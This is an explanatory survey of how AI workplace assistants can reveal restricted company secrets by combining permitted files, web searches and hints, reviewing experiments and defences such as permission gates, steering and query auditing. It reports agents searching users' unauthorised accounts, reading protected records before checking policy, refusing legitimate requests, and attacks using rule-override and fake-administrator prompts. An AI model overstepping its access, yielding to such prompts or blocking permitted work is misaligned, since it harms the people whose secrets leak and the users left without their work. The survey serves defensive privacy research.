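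Restricting only what analysts can read would leave a gap. Suppose one analyst works for Bank A and an oil company, and another works for Bank B and the same oil company. The first could copy Bank A's plans into the oil company's files, where the second could read them. The model therefore lets an analyst write to a client's files only if she can't read any other client's unsanitised files, meaning those that could still identify the company. The rule is harsh, because an analyst who has read two clients' unsanitised files can't write to either client's files.

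The model also requires someone to define the conflict classes in advance, which is easy for rival banks but hard for scattered clues to an office closure. A consultancy with three competing banks as clients needs at least three analysts to serve them, and the model doesn't stop those analysts from sharing information in conversation.

### The same problems in an assistant

An office assistant summarises files instead of computing totals about people, but some defences that sound natural for it are versions of the old database rules. Suppose the company allows a summary of next year's office plans only if it draws on at least ten files. This is a minimum-group rule, and Dana can ask for two summaries that differ by one file and compare them, much as she compared two payroll totals.

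A program that checks each draft answer against the closure plan has the same problem as the auditor of a statistical database. It blocks answers based on the plan's contents, so an employee can learn about the plan from which questions it blocks. A program that decides without consulting the plan avoids this, but it has to block many harmless questions about Leeds.

If the assistant judges each answer separately, it also fails to account for what Dana learned last week. A log of her questions would cover that but not what a colleague learned this morning, so the log would have to include everyone who might talk to her, which in Leeds means the whole office. After a few weeks, the assistant could be refusing Dana's questions because of what other people had asked.

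Vaguer answers are less useful to people who need precise ones. If the assistant rounds every office budget to the nearest million, it may hide the closure from Dana, but the finance team that has to pay the Leeds rent will go back to the spreadsheet.

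## Can an assistant reveal a restricted fact using only permitted documents?

Yes, and every permission check can work as designed while it happens. Suppose Dana asks the assistant for recent news about the Leeds office. The closure plan stays in the planners' folder, and the assistant never reads it. But it finds three other items that any employee may open:

- a letter from the property team ending the lease on Canal House on 31 March
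- a recruitment list that marks every vacancy in cost centre 4410 as frozen
- a January calendar entry for the election of employee representatives in Leeds

None of these documents mentions a closure. The assistant opens the staff directory, which lists Canal House as the address of the Leeds office and 4410 as its cost centre. It also learned in training that British companies often hold elections for staff representatives because the law makes them consult those representatives before making 20 or more people redundant at one site. It replies that the Leeds office appears to be closing at the end of March, probably with redundancies.

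### What the assistant adds

Dana could have opened all of these files herself. The assistant adds a wider search, the joining of what it finds, and background knowledge. A rough calculation shows how they work together. Suppose a well-informed colleague would put the chance of Leeds closing next year at 2% before reading anything. Suppose also that a lease termination is 10 times as likely at an office that is about to close as at one that isn't, a hiring freeze 4 times and an election of representatives 15 times. If the clues are otherwise unrelated, the odds multiply:

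(2 / 98) × 10 × 4 × 15 ≈ 12, or about 12 to 1

| Clues read | Chance that Leeds is closing |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Hiring freeze | 8% |
| Lease letter | 17% |
| Election | 23% |
| All three | 92% |

Search determines which clues enter the calculation, and background knowledge supplies the multipliers. To join the clues, the assistant must notice that an address and a cost centre belong to the same office, then do the multiplication. The numbers are invented, and real clues overlap, so the true figure would probably be below 92%. Still, someone who checked each file separately for signs of the closure would find nothing worth restricting.

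The search matters because Dana would be unlikely to look for a cost centre code in a recruitment list. Agents can be very persistent when information is missing. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents a form to fill in and only some of the details it asked for. A person would often leave the other fields blank, but the agents tended to look through the user's other accounts and files. Across three agent programs and six models, an average of about 37% of outcomes involved unauthorised disclosure. The user hadn't authorised those sources for the task, so the experiment shows how far agents will search but doesn't test what they can infer from permitted files.

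### Why the database defences don't carry over

Statistical databases can limit the size and overlap of the groups a user queries, but those limits rely on counting people. They don't work for "Any news about the Leeds office?" because the question has no group to count. Dana can also ask it in hundreds of ways.

The database's owner also knows which values to protect. An auditor can calculate whether a set of answers reveals someone's salary because salaries are a column in a table. The closure isn't stated in any file Dana can open, and nobody has given the assistant a list of company secrets. Such a list would be hard to write in advance. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a record that is harmless when software stores it may become revealing only when later records are added. The property team could have filed the lease letter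 months before HR froze the vacancies.

Adding noise doesn't work either, because a lease letter with the wrong date is useless. The closest precedent is the aggregation problem, in which individually harmless entries reveal a secret when combined.

The assistant also does the reasoning. To find the site manager's salary, Dana had to know about trackers, choose four questions and do the subtraction. With the assistant, she only has to ask for news and needn't suspect anything. Dwork's argument that no useful release is safe against every reader's outside knowledge applies more strongly when the software supplies that knowledge to everyone.

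The company is better protected here than in the salary example, because the assistant gives Dana a likely explanation that could be wrong, whereas subtraction gave her an exact salary. A company moving to a bigger building across Leeds might also end its lease, pause hiring and consult staff, so the assistant might start a false rumour. The company would find that rumour awkward to deny if it wants to stay silent the next time a rumour is true.

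### Experiments on joining harmless pieces

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, built 1,000 invented tasks to test the step in which an assistant joins separate facts. In their example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for a manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar has a matching lunch. The guest's contact card identifies a recruiter at a competitor, and the employee's search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant sends the manager a report suggesting that the employee is looking for a job.

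Six models attempted tasks in which no single source supported a sensitive conclusion, but two or more sources together did. The user's request never required that conclusion, and nobody attacked the system. In each task, the model read descriptions of six tools, picked the ones it needed and wrote an answer from their stored results. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, and their answers stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The rate of revealing it was 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two sources and 93.4% when it depended on five.

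The rates are high partly because Qiao and colleagues worked backwards from each secret and put a fragment of it in every source the task required, so a model that did the task properly read every fragment. They say the results don't estimate how often such leaks happen in real use. The increase in leaks from two sources to five might also reverse in an office, where the search has to find the fragments first. If it has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it finds both of two fragments 64% of the time and all five 33% of the time. Combined with the measured rates, that means leaks in roughly 50% of cases with two fragments and 31% with five.

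The researchers also switched on step-by-step reasoning for four of the models, and leaks in the final answer fell from 89.4% to 81.4%. In 11% of cases, however, the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning text, which some products show to the user.

Yang and colleagues found much lower rates with a similar design. Their 288 invented cases spread the pieces over several conversations with an assistant that has a long-term memory. In one example, the user gives the date of an appointment, later mentions a booking code, and later still comes across a directory entry explaining that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The user then asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list. When the model could read every past conversation, it linked the person to the full secret (the service, the place and the date) in 22.9% of cases. With six memory systems, it did so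 in 5.9 to 13.9% of cases, and with no history it never made the link.

Several differences could explain the gap between 22.9% and 88.6%. Yang and colleagues counted only complete disclosures that occurred in at least two of three attempts, and they told the model not to volunteer private facts. Their main test also used a small model, which completed the ordinary task in only 18.1% of cases even with the full history. Neither figure is a reliable guide to what a workplace assistant would do.

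Their more useful finding is that a model can have all the information needed to work out a secret and still not combine it. One memory system, A-Mem, supplied every relevant value in every attempt, but the full secret appeared in only 14.4% of the model's answers. In a separate test, removing the details that connected the records could change whether the secret appeared, even though all the sensitive values remained. In the Leeds case, the staff directory connects the records. Without it, the assistant may not connect the lease letter and the frozen vacancies to the same office, yet few companies would treat a staff directory as sensitive.

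Memory software may also combine some of the information in advance. A-Mem, which stores linked notes, led to disclosure in 40 cases. In 15 of those, the model did not disclose the secret when it read the full history instead.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses the same problem mathematically. A designer can limit how much each agent's output reveals about the sensitive information that agent holds, measured as

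I(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

where *O*ᵢ is the output of agent *i*, *S*ᵢ is its sensitive information, and I is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Even if every agent stays within its limit, a chain of agents that reuse each other's outputs can reveal much more. Office files can combine in a similar way. Suppose an open memo gives a closing date for "site 6", and an open parking plan lists site 6 as Leeds. If the company has eight offices, the memo alone gives Dana a one-in-eight chance that the site is hers, and the parking plan alone contains nothing about closures. With both, she knows.

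Splitting the files between several assistants doesn't solve the problem. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, gave each of several agents one harmless table. An attacking agent then questioned them in turn. In one of the study's 119 scenarios, it combined flight lists, payment methods, staff details and approvals to find out who had flown to Honolulu at the company's expense. Agents that reasoned step by step about only their own table stopped the attacker in 31.1% of sensitive cases with Qwen3-32B, 34.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% with GPT-5.

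The attacker received a correct plan in advance, so these results are close to a worst case. Dana has no such plan, but a colleague who had heard a rumour would have part of one.

### What a reader can work out from hints

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave an early demonstration that language models can infer personal attributes, such as location, income and sex, that writers haven't stated. The models combined ordinary text with general knowledge about how people write and live.

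*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant's messages also let readers infer private facts about the person it writes for. The assistant has a memory of 27 everyday statements about an invented person, plus three records that point to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or financial distress. It answers a routine request on the person's behalf, for instance about a hotel or a company dinner. A second model then reads the reply and guesses the person's private attributes.

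A reader might guess correctly by luck or from the rest of the person's profile. The researchers therefore repeated each test without the three sensitive records and subtracted that success rate from the original. They also counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the attribute. The 950 test cases combined 10 people, 10 attributes and 10 tasks, leaving out implausible pairs.

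| Model | Reply named the attribute | Reader's first guess was right, above the control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% |

On average, the reader guessed the attribute 16 percentage points more often than the reply named it. The columns overlap because a reader can easily guess an attribute that the reply names. Muse Spark therefore leaked mostly by naming the attribute, while GPT-6.1 Sol leaked mostly through hints. A case counted as a leak if any of five sampled replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. Two of the models never named the attribute when told not to overshare, but the reader still guessed it in 21.0% and 13.0% of cases.

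The hints were usually helpful details that nobody had asked for, such as a request for a small fridge for medication or for a return before sunset on Friday. Removing the name of the condition from the assistant's memory lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's leakage rate only from 35.8% to 30.3%, so a filter that searches for the word "diabetes" would miss most of these hints.

Some hints reveal a fact only to readers with the relevant knowledge. A hotel guest's emailed request to avoid high-purine food suggests gout, but many clerks wouldn't know that. A clerk who pastes the email into an assistant and asks what it implies can use the model's knowledge.

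Unlike Dana's assistant in the Leeds case, which has only the clues, Huang and colleagues' assistant had the secret in its memory and hinted at it. Their experiment is closer to a case where a director's assistant has read the closure plan and asks a supplier for a short contract "until the end of March".

### Web searches that reveal company files

An assistant that uses the web can also reveal information from company files to outsiders through its search terms. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, tested this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which alternate between invented company documents and public web pages. Each answer becomes part of the next question. For example, an agent learns from an internal file that online traffic at a shop called Lee's Market grew by 15% in 2020. It then has to find the year in which Instagram's share of some content was also 15%.

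A second model, standing in for a search provider, receives only the agent's web searches. Two searches about Lee's Market's traffic growth in 2020, followed by one containing "15%", may be enough for this model to work out the private figure. The researchers counted a leak if any of its answers or claims about the private documents was at least partly right.

An agent using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, completed 48.7% of tasks and leaked information in 34.0%. Training it only to complete tasks raised completion to 59.3%, but leaks rose to 51.8% because it searched more. The researchers then added a penalty for searches that a classifier judged revealing, either alone or together with earlier ones. Leaks fell to 6.5%, and completion dropped only slightly, to 58.1%. This version still searched the web more often than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of searches instead of 42.9%.

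The measured leak rate depends heavily on which model plays the search provider. On a subset of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 found leaks in 52.0% of the untrained agent's attempts, while the researchers' usual judge found them in 38.3%. Both judges ranked the three versions of the agent in the same order. The test also gives the search provider every query from one task in order, without any other traffic, and uses documents from only three invented companies. The headline rate combines leaks from a single search with leaks that appear only when several searches are read together.

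If an employee is planning the Leeds closure and their assistant searches for office clearance firms in Leeds, the minimum consultation period and redundancy pay after 12 years' service, the search provider could infer the closure before Dana does.

### Which tests resemble Dana's case?

Two other experiments use workplace material. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that write messages to managers, staff, colleagues and outsiders from the sender's own emails, chats and files. The assistant has to include the facts the recipient needs and leave out sensitive ones.

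*Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Dana's situation. It simulates company records on subjects such as finance, staff and strategy, with questions from interns, analysts, department managers and executives. The model reads whole records and has to give each person only what their role allows. But the researchers built the records so that the more sensitive layers contain facts that "cannot be inferred from lower layers". This simplifies scoring, but it excludes the problem Dana's question raises, where permitted documents together reveal a restricted fact.

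| Test | Source of the information | Who might learn the secret | Does the secret depend on joining pieces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | A user's accounts and tools | Whoever reads the answer | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | A user's past conversations | Whoever reads a later answer | Yes |
| Patil and colleagues | Tables split between agents | An agent that questions the others | Yes |
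| Huang and colleagues | A user's stored memories | The recipient of a message | No, the reader infers it from hints |
| Gurung and colleagues | Company files | A web search provider | Sometimes |
| Fu and colleagues | An employee's emails, chats and files | The recipient of a message | No |
| Srivastav and colleagues | Company records | Employees in less senior roles | No, the design rules it out |

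None of these experiments measures how often an ordinary employee, using an assistant on files they are allowed to open, learns something the company meant to keep from them. They also do not measure how many of a real company's secrets can be inferred from its unrestricted files, or how often an assistant reaches a convincing but false conclusion.

A company could test whether its assistant reveals restricted facts by using a closure or merger it has since announced. It could restore its files and permissions as they stood a month before the announcement, then ask the assistant everyday questions from an ordinary employee's account. A second group could look for the answer using only keyword search. Removing one file at a time would show which files the assistant's conclusion depended on. A real secret is better for this test than an invented one because the testers would not have planted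 the clues.

Researchers have had little reason to study this kind of leak. Qiao and colleagues cite a review of 1,322 papers on AI privacy, which found that 92% of them concerned memorised training data or direct disclosure in chat. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* groups the main threats by the component they target, such as the database or the search, but an employee who receives an accurate answer from permitted files hasn't attacked any component.

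### Does it count as a leak?

**Nothing leaks if every source was permitted.** Bhatt and colleagues take a strong version of this position, saying that fixed access checks on everyone involved can eliminate information leakage. That is defensible if a leak means disclosing content from a file the reader may not open. Somebody decided to open the lease letter to all staff, and Dana doesn't need a reason to read it. Software can also enforce this rule. An assistant that respects permissions hasn't read the closure plan, so it can't know that the conclusion it draws is secret. To make it hold back, the planners would have to tell it what to hide, and its refusals could then give the secret away, as an auditor's can.

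Suppose an employee collects the lease letter, the frozen vacancies and the election notice, then posts them on the staff website under the heading "Leeds closes in March". The planners would say that the plan had leaked even though every source was open, because nobody had agreed to announce a closure when the property team shared the contract date. Checking permission to read each file shows whether the software followed its access rules, but not whether the company lost control of its secret.

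**The effort of working out restricted facts used to protect them, and assistants have removed that protection.** Bargury's argument about friction, which John reported when discussing badly shared files, applies more strongly to inference. An employee who finds an overshared redundancy list only has to read it. To infer the closure, Dana would have had to find the right files, see the connection between them and know why companies elect representatives. An assistant makes all of that easy.

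This explains why a company could leave the lease letter open for years without trouble, but it doesn't give a workable rule. The effort needed to work out the secret never protected it from the office manager who handles the lease, or from anyone curious enough to spend an afternoon on it. If making an inference easier counts as a leak, then so does every improvement in search, and no company would accept slow search for everything to protect a few secrets. These experiments also don't show how much easier an assistant makes the inference, because they tested models and did not time employees doing the same work by hand.

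**Privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting in which people shared it.** This is the central idea of contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. As Fu and colleagues summarise it, five things describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes from sender to recipient. A flow violates privacy if it breaks the norms of its setting, even if no one has bypassed an access control.

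| | The lease letter in the property folder | The assistant's answer to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| About | A building | The people who work there |
| Sender | The property team | An assistant drawing on several teams' files |
| Recipient | All staff | Dana |
| Type of information | A contract date | A plan that could cost people their jobs |
| Terms | For running the building | None that the teams agreed to |

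Only the recipient hasn't really changed, and that is the only part a permission list checks. So contextual integrity explains what went wrong better than permissions or effort do. It also allows distinctions that a permission list can't make. For example, the same conclusion might be appropriate for a facilities manager who has to arrange the move.

Contextual integrity is difficult to apply here because Nissenbaum was writing about privacy, and a closure plan is mainly a company's secret, not a person's. The norms are also in dispute. Dana could reasonably say that people whose jobs are at risk should hear early, and the law on consultation partly supports her. A patient has a stronger claim to keep an illness from an employer than an employer has to keep a closure from its staff. The theory doesn't automatically favour whoever owns the files, so a company that adopts it may dislike some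 of its conclusions.

Software also struggles to apply such norms. Fu and colleagues gave nine models 125 workplace tasks that involved writing a message. Each task usually included four facts that the message needed and four that it should leave out. Depending on the model, the message included at least one sensitive fact in 15.8 to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 leaked sensitive facts least often, but it also left out nearly half of the facts that the recipient needed. Messages to managers leaked more than messages to staff, which suggests that models filter less when writing to someone senior.

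Those cases were easy in one respect, because each sensitive fact was written down in a source. Human reviewers agreed with the researchers' labels for 82.5 to 95.0% of the facts. None of Dana's files mention the closure, so there is no sentence for a reviewer to label or a model to leave out.

The planners are better placed than the assistant to deal with this because they know the secret. Before they freeze the vacancies, one of them could ask the assistant about Leeds from an ordinary employee's account. If the answer already suggests a closure, they can restrict the next revealing file before anyone reads it. Restricting the lease letter at that stage would help less, since Dana may already have read it.

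## How well do the defences work, and what do they cost?

In the October 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, 108 of the 118 papers (92%) report an improvement from their own defence. Nine report mixed results, and one reports that its method made things worse.

That record is weak evidence about leaks, because most of the papers mainly measure something else. Only 21 of them (17.8%) focus on whether a user received protected content or an attacker could reconstruct it. The largest group, 47 papers, mostly tests resistance to tampering, such as planted documents that produce wrong answers. Another 18 test whether an owner can prove afterwards that someone used their documents. Defences succeed less often on stricter measures. Only three of the six papers that mainly count leaked names, phone numbers and similar details report a clear improvement.

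The tests are also easier than real use. Only 16 papers model an authorised user such as Dana, and only 11 model an attacker who adapts to earlier answers. The most popular test collections contain encyclopedia articles and web pages, which hold few secrets, so a low leak rate on them may mean little. Researchers nearly always test their own defence against attacks they programmed themselves, and Liu and colleagues gave just one paper a good mark for independence. They also had serious concerns about 72 papers (61%) that report single figures with no measure of uncertainty.

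Xu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their survey of 135 works. In 31 of 64 papers on attacks, the attacker does not choose a single target in advance, but takes whatever they can get from the system or tries to influence the answers to future questions. Only two of 56 papers on defences deal with that kind of attacker.

### A filter that stopped copying but not leaking

Liu and colleagues' test of a filter for copied text shows how much the choice of measure matters. They used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, and people wrote three questions about each one to check which facts had leaked. The attacker was a program that never saw those questions. It could ask the system three questions of its own, and it saw each answer, including any deletions or refusals, before choosing the next question.

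Without the filter, the attacker extracted a 20-token passage from 72.5% of the documents when the system used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 67.5% with the even smaller Qwen2.5-3B. With the filter, it extracted none. But it still recovered many of the facts (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Defence | Facts recovered, Qwen3-8B | Facts recovered, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% (45.8–73.3) | 40.8% (27.5–54.2) |
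| Filter | 48.3% (36.7–60.8) | 31.7% (20.8–41.7) |
| Filter, and an instruction to summarise | 39.2% (27.5–50.8) | 14.2% (6.7–22.5) |
| Filter, and a permission check before the model reads | 22.5% (13.3–31.7) | 18.3% (10.8–26.7) |

Each row covers 40 documents and 120 facts, so 48.3% means 58 facts. The intervals with and without the filter overlap, so the filter may have protected very few facts. The permission check did better, although it blocked only some of the documents. The policy let users ask about the others but not quote them.

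The model's general knowledge probably explains part of the leakage, because with the filter on, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the Wikipedia facts through Qwen3-8B but only 24.4% of the facts from scientific papers. A company's private files would probably be less familiar to the model than either source.

The attacker had only 5.0% of the facts after two questions, so most of the leakage came with the third. An earlier version of the filter compared exact text, and 96 to 100% of successful copies got past it when the attacker broke up the wording with separators.

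The filter does little harm to ordinary answers. In a separate test on four small models, it changed 7 to 17% of them, and about 5% of all ordinary answers scored lower on accuracy. Heavier treatment of the text does more harm. Liu and colleagues cite a method that withholds passages according to how closely they match the question. It reduced copying but lowered a score for answer quality from 0.39 to 0.13. Another method, which hides names and other identifying details, caused a drop of up to 35% in the share of relevant passages found.

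### Fixed checks and learned ones

In tests, a permission filter in the database leaks nothing as long as someone keeps its permission data correct. A learned filter replaces some of this maintenance with a model's judgement.

In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for small models that a company can run itself. An administrator describes each role in ordinary language. A model decides whether a question suits the asker's role, writes the answer, and checks whether it suits the role. A smaller model also checks the answer against the retrieved passages.

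Because companies don't publish their confidential files, the researchers used 603 spells from Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game in which only certain kinds of character can use each spell. A wizard who asked about a healing spell, for example, should get no answer. The system was supposed to block 261 of the 389 test questions.

Each filter's F1 score combines precision (the share of blocked questions that were forbidden) with recall (the share of forbidden questions that were blocked). A perfect filter scores 1. The best version of ARBITER reached 0.89, and a simple filter that matched the user's role against tags on each spell reached 0.93 to 0.94.

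The gap is larger than it looks, because the best version of the learned filter let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions, judging by its precision and recall, while the simple filter let through about five. Both refused roughly a quarter of the legitimate questions, so the learned filter did not make up for its leaks by answering more legitimate questions.

Some of the simple filter's errors occurred because the model had learned the game's rules in training, so it could describe a spell even when the filter had withheld the document. It would not know the Leeds plan unless the company had trained it on the plan, so a simple filter should do better in an office. With the learned filter, nobody has to tag every document, but each question needs at least three passes through a model.

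Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, try to control a model that has already read restricted material. As a model processes text, each layer holds a list of numbers called the hidden state. The researchers found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts these numbers in a few consistent directions. In one model with 3,584 numbers per state, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

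PERMIT changes the hidden state only along such directions while the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* + α · *R*ᵀ(ψ(*Rh*) − *Rh*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *R* picks out the permission-related directions, ψ is a small adjustment trained for each permission level, and α sets its strength. The rest of the model stays the same.

In tests on medical, financial, logistics and staff documents, two models with no controls leaked restricted details in about 97% of cases. Permission rules written into the prompt cut the leak rate to 9.0% with Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 42.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. PERMIT cut the rate to 0.0% and 2.5%, respectively. The answers kept most of the permitted content and took at most 0.3 seconds longer.

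Sun and colleagues say that PERMIT gives no formal guarantee and should strengthen access control, not replace it. They tested prompts that told the model to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator. Information leaked in 1.0% of cases with PERMIT, compared with 14.0% with rules in the prompt. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

The method also needs access to the model's internals and, in this study, used about 3,000 example questions and answers for each permission level. That is feasible for a few standard roles, but an office where nearly everyone has different permissions would need far too many adjustments. The Leeds planners could also hardly write thousands of examples about a plan that only five people know.

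### Telling the model to be discreet

Instructions in the prompt are the cheapest defence, but their effect varies widely between models (9.0% and 42.2% above). Liu and colleagues also tested an instruction to give a short summary in the model's own words, without the copying filter. After they allowed for what the model could answer without the document, the instruction changed the recovery of facts on Qwen3-8B by only −0.4 percentage points (interval −8.3 to 7.5). Their automatic check missed about half of the leaks that people noticed, so it may also have missed a small effect of the instruction.

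Huang and colleagues, who tested whether readers could infer private facts from an assistant's messages, repeated their experiment with an instruction not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needs. The results were:

| Model | Reply named the attribute | Reader's first guess was right | One of three guesses was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
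| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

The last two columns again show the rate above the control. The instruction is worth adding because it reduced both kinds of leak in every model, while the share of replies that met all the task's requirements fell by at most 2.3 points. But it worked much better on plain statements than on hints. More reasoning didn't help with the hints. With the instruction in place, GPT-6.1 Sol's first-guess rate was 24.8% at low reasoning effort, 21.0% at medium and 23.9% at high.

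Huang and colleagues suggest removing memories the task doesn't need before the assistant drafts a reply, or having a second model rewrite the reply, but they did not test either defence. Both would suit a director's assistant writing to a supplier, but would do little to stop Dana's assistant from inferring the closure from open files.

### Agents that read before they check

An agent may have wider access than the person it works for, so the defence depends partly on the agent's own judgement. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), published in November, tests that judgement. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a new supplier. Company policy says that the agent may open the supplier's bank details only after someone has verified the supplier. An agent that fetches the policy and the bank details together might find that the verification failed and correctly refuse to pay, but it would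 already have read the confidential details.

Each task has two versions with the same request, which is legitimate in one and forbidden in the other. The agent has to look up a record to tell which version it has. The agent passes only if it completes the legitimate version and breaks no rule in either.

The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of 100 tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. Gemini never took a forbidden action beyond reading, but it read protected records too early in 34.3% of the forbidden cases. GPT 6.2 Astra seldom read records too early, but it refused or put off 31.8% of the legitimate requests. Across all the models, 78.3% of the violations in forbidden cases were reads made too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already found the facts it needed.

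A short checklist almost eliminated the problem in a second set of tasks, which Zhao and Lin fixed before running any model. It named the policy and the conditions to confirm, but didn't say whether they held. On the 12 tasks that restricted reading, the pass rates were:

| Model | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% |
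| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% |

Agents can apparently apply an access rule when told to look for it. The evidence is weak, though, because only Doubao's gain remained statistically significant after Zhao and Lin corrected for multiple comparisons. Someone also has to know which conditions to put on the checklist, and Zhao and Lin did not test a general reminder to check authorisation first.

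If an agent searches with the asker's own permissions, SharePoint blocks any read the asker isn't allowed to make, whatever the agent tries to do. The checklist is useful for conditions that a file's access list doesn't express, such as "only after verification". Even for these conditions, Zhao and Lin recommend that the business system enforce the rule.

### Who writes the rules?

A rule-based gate takes the access decision away from the model. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Each document is labelled with its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. For a patient's chart, the person asking needs both a permitted role and a recorded link to that patient, so doctors can open only their own patients' charts. The gate doesn't use the text of the question, so clever wording can't change the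 decision.

The researchers created a fictional clinic with 105 documents and 24 people. The gate's decisions matched the written policy for all 2,520 combinations of person and document. This shows only that they programmed the gate correctly, since the policy defined the right answers.

They then had six models from Anthropic and OpenAI write the labels, one of them in two settings. These models were older than the ones in DeputyBench. They chose the right sensitivity level for 78 to 86% of documents, but the right list of roles for only 23 to 80%. As a result, the gate wrongly released 9 to 64 documents and wrongly refused 26 to 100 of the 259 legitimate requests. Labelling the same documents five times with identical instructions changed 13 to 124 decisions, and a majority vote didn't reliably help.

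Newer models may do better, but Thornton and colleagues argue that ability isn't the main problem. A document can show that it contains a diagnosis, but it usually doesn't state which staff the clinic wants to let read it, so a person has to decide. Their evidence is weaker because the reference labels also came from a single person, and other experts might have disagreed with some of them. That doesn't affect the finding that individual models gave inconsistent answers.

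*PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) uses a model to translate a written privacy policy into database queries. One such rule lets a senior doctor share a diagnosis with a junior doctor they supervise who is on the patient's care team. The model translates the rule once, and people can inspect the result before anyone uses it. The database then applies the rule to each question without a model's judgement. The researchers report no leakage if the translation is correct, but the best models reached an F1 of 89% at translating.

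PIMENTO also checks for rules that undermine each other. If the database records that a diagnosis determines whether someone has HIV, a rule that hides HIV status conflicts with one that shows the diagnosis. This is a form of inference control, but it works only for connections that someone has declared, and people are unlikely to record that a lease letter, frozen vacancies and a staff election together imply a closure.

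Both systems take a lot of preparation. Thornton and colleagues also assume that users act in good faith. Their gate controls which documents reach the model, but not what the model says afterwards. PIMENTO works on text that other software has already turned into database tables, which suits patient records better than a folder of memos.

### Privacy budgets for documents

Differential privacy can limit how much any single document affects an assistant's answers. In one approach that Liu and colleagues list, several copies of a model read different groups of documents and vote on each next word, and the software adds noise to the vote. A fact that appears in only one document can affect only one copy's votes. This would help hide the closure plan, but also the date in the only letter about the lease. The answers to many office questions are in a single file, so a strict version would often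 fail at ordinary work.

The privacy budget, ε, also has to cover many answers. Liu and colleagues describe Private-RAG, a 2025 system that answered hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10, where adding up the ε for each answer would have given about 1,000. It keeps a separate budget for each document and deducts from the budgets of the documents that contribute to an answer. When a document's budget runs out, the system permanently stops retrieving it.

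In a company, the most useful files would become unavailable first. The staff handbook might be gone within days, while a file nobody asks about would remain available for years. Restoring the handbook with a fresh privacy budget would weaken the privacy guarantee.

A budget of 10 also allows someone's odds to shift by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. If Dana thought there was one chance in 10,000 that a particular document was in the collection, she could become 69% sure of it without breaking the guarantee. For a fact spread over twelve files, the combined limit would be 120, which gives no practical protection.

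In practice, attackers usually learn much less. One system that Liu and colleagues describe reduced an attacker's accuracy at telling whether a record was in the collection from 70.2% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the system's own accuracy fell by 2.6%. Much tighter privacy budgets can ruin the text. When another system set ε between 0.01 and 0.05, the model could no longer predict words sensibly.

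Sadia and colleagues use the method for counts, which suit it better. Their system can treat records the asker is already allowed to see as public and calibrate the noise only to the rest, which can make the answer more accurate. A hospital researcher could then get a useful estimate of how many patients reacted badly to a drug. The method is less suited to an employee's question about next year's office plans, because the answer isn't a count.

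### Could an assistant audit its users' questions?

Query auditing, which checks each new answer against everything a person has already learned, is aimed directly at inference. In an assistant, it might work like this:

1. The planners give the software a list of protected facts, such as "Leeds closes in March".
2. The software keeps a log of the answers each employee has received.
3. Before it sends a new answer, a second model reads the log and the draft and estimates how easily a reader could now infer a protected fact.
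4. If the risk is too high, the assistant shortens the answer or refuses.

Researchers have tested parts of this. Liu and colleagues tried a filter that remembers the text it has released during a conversation. When an attacker requested each protected passage in four pieces, the ordinary filter let through 4 of 52 passages with one model, and the version with a memory let through none. Gurung and colleagues trained an agent to avoid web searches that would reveal company information when combined with earlier ones. Private-RAG tracks each document's total influence. These methods track copied words, outgoing searches and the influence of single documents, but the auditor would have to track what an employee can conclude.

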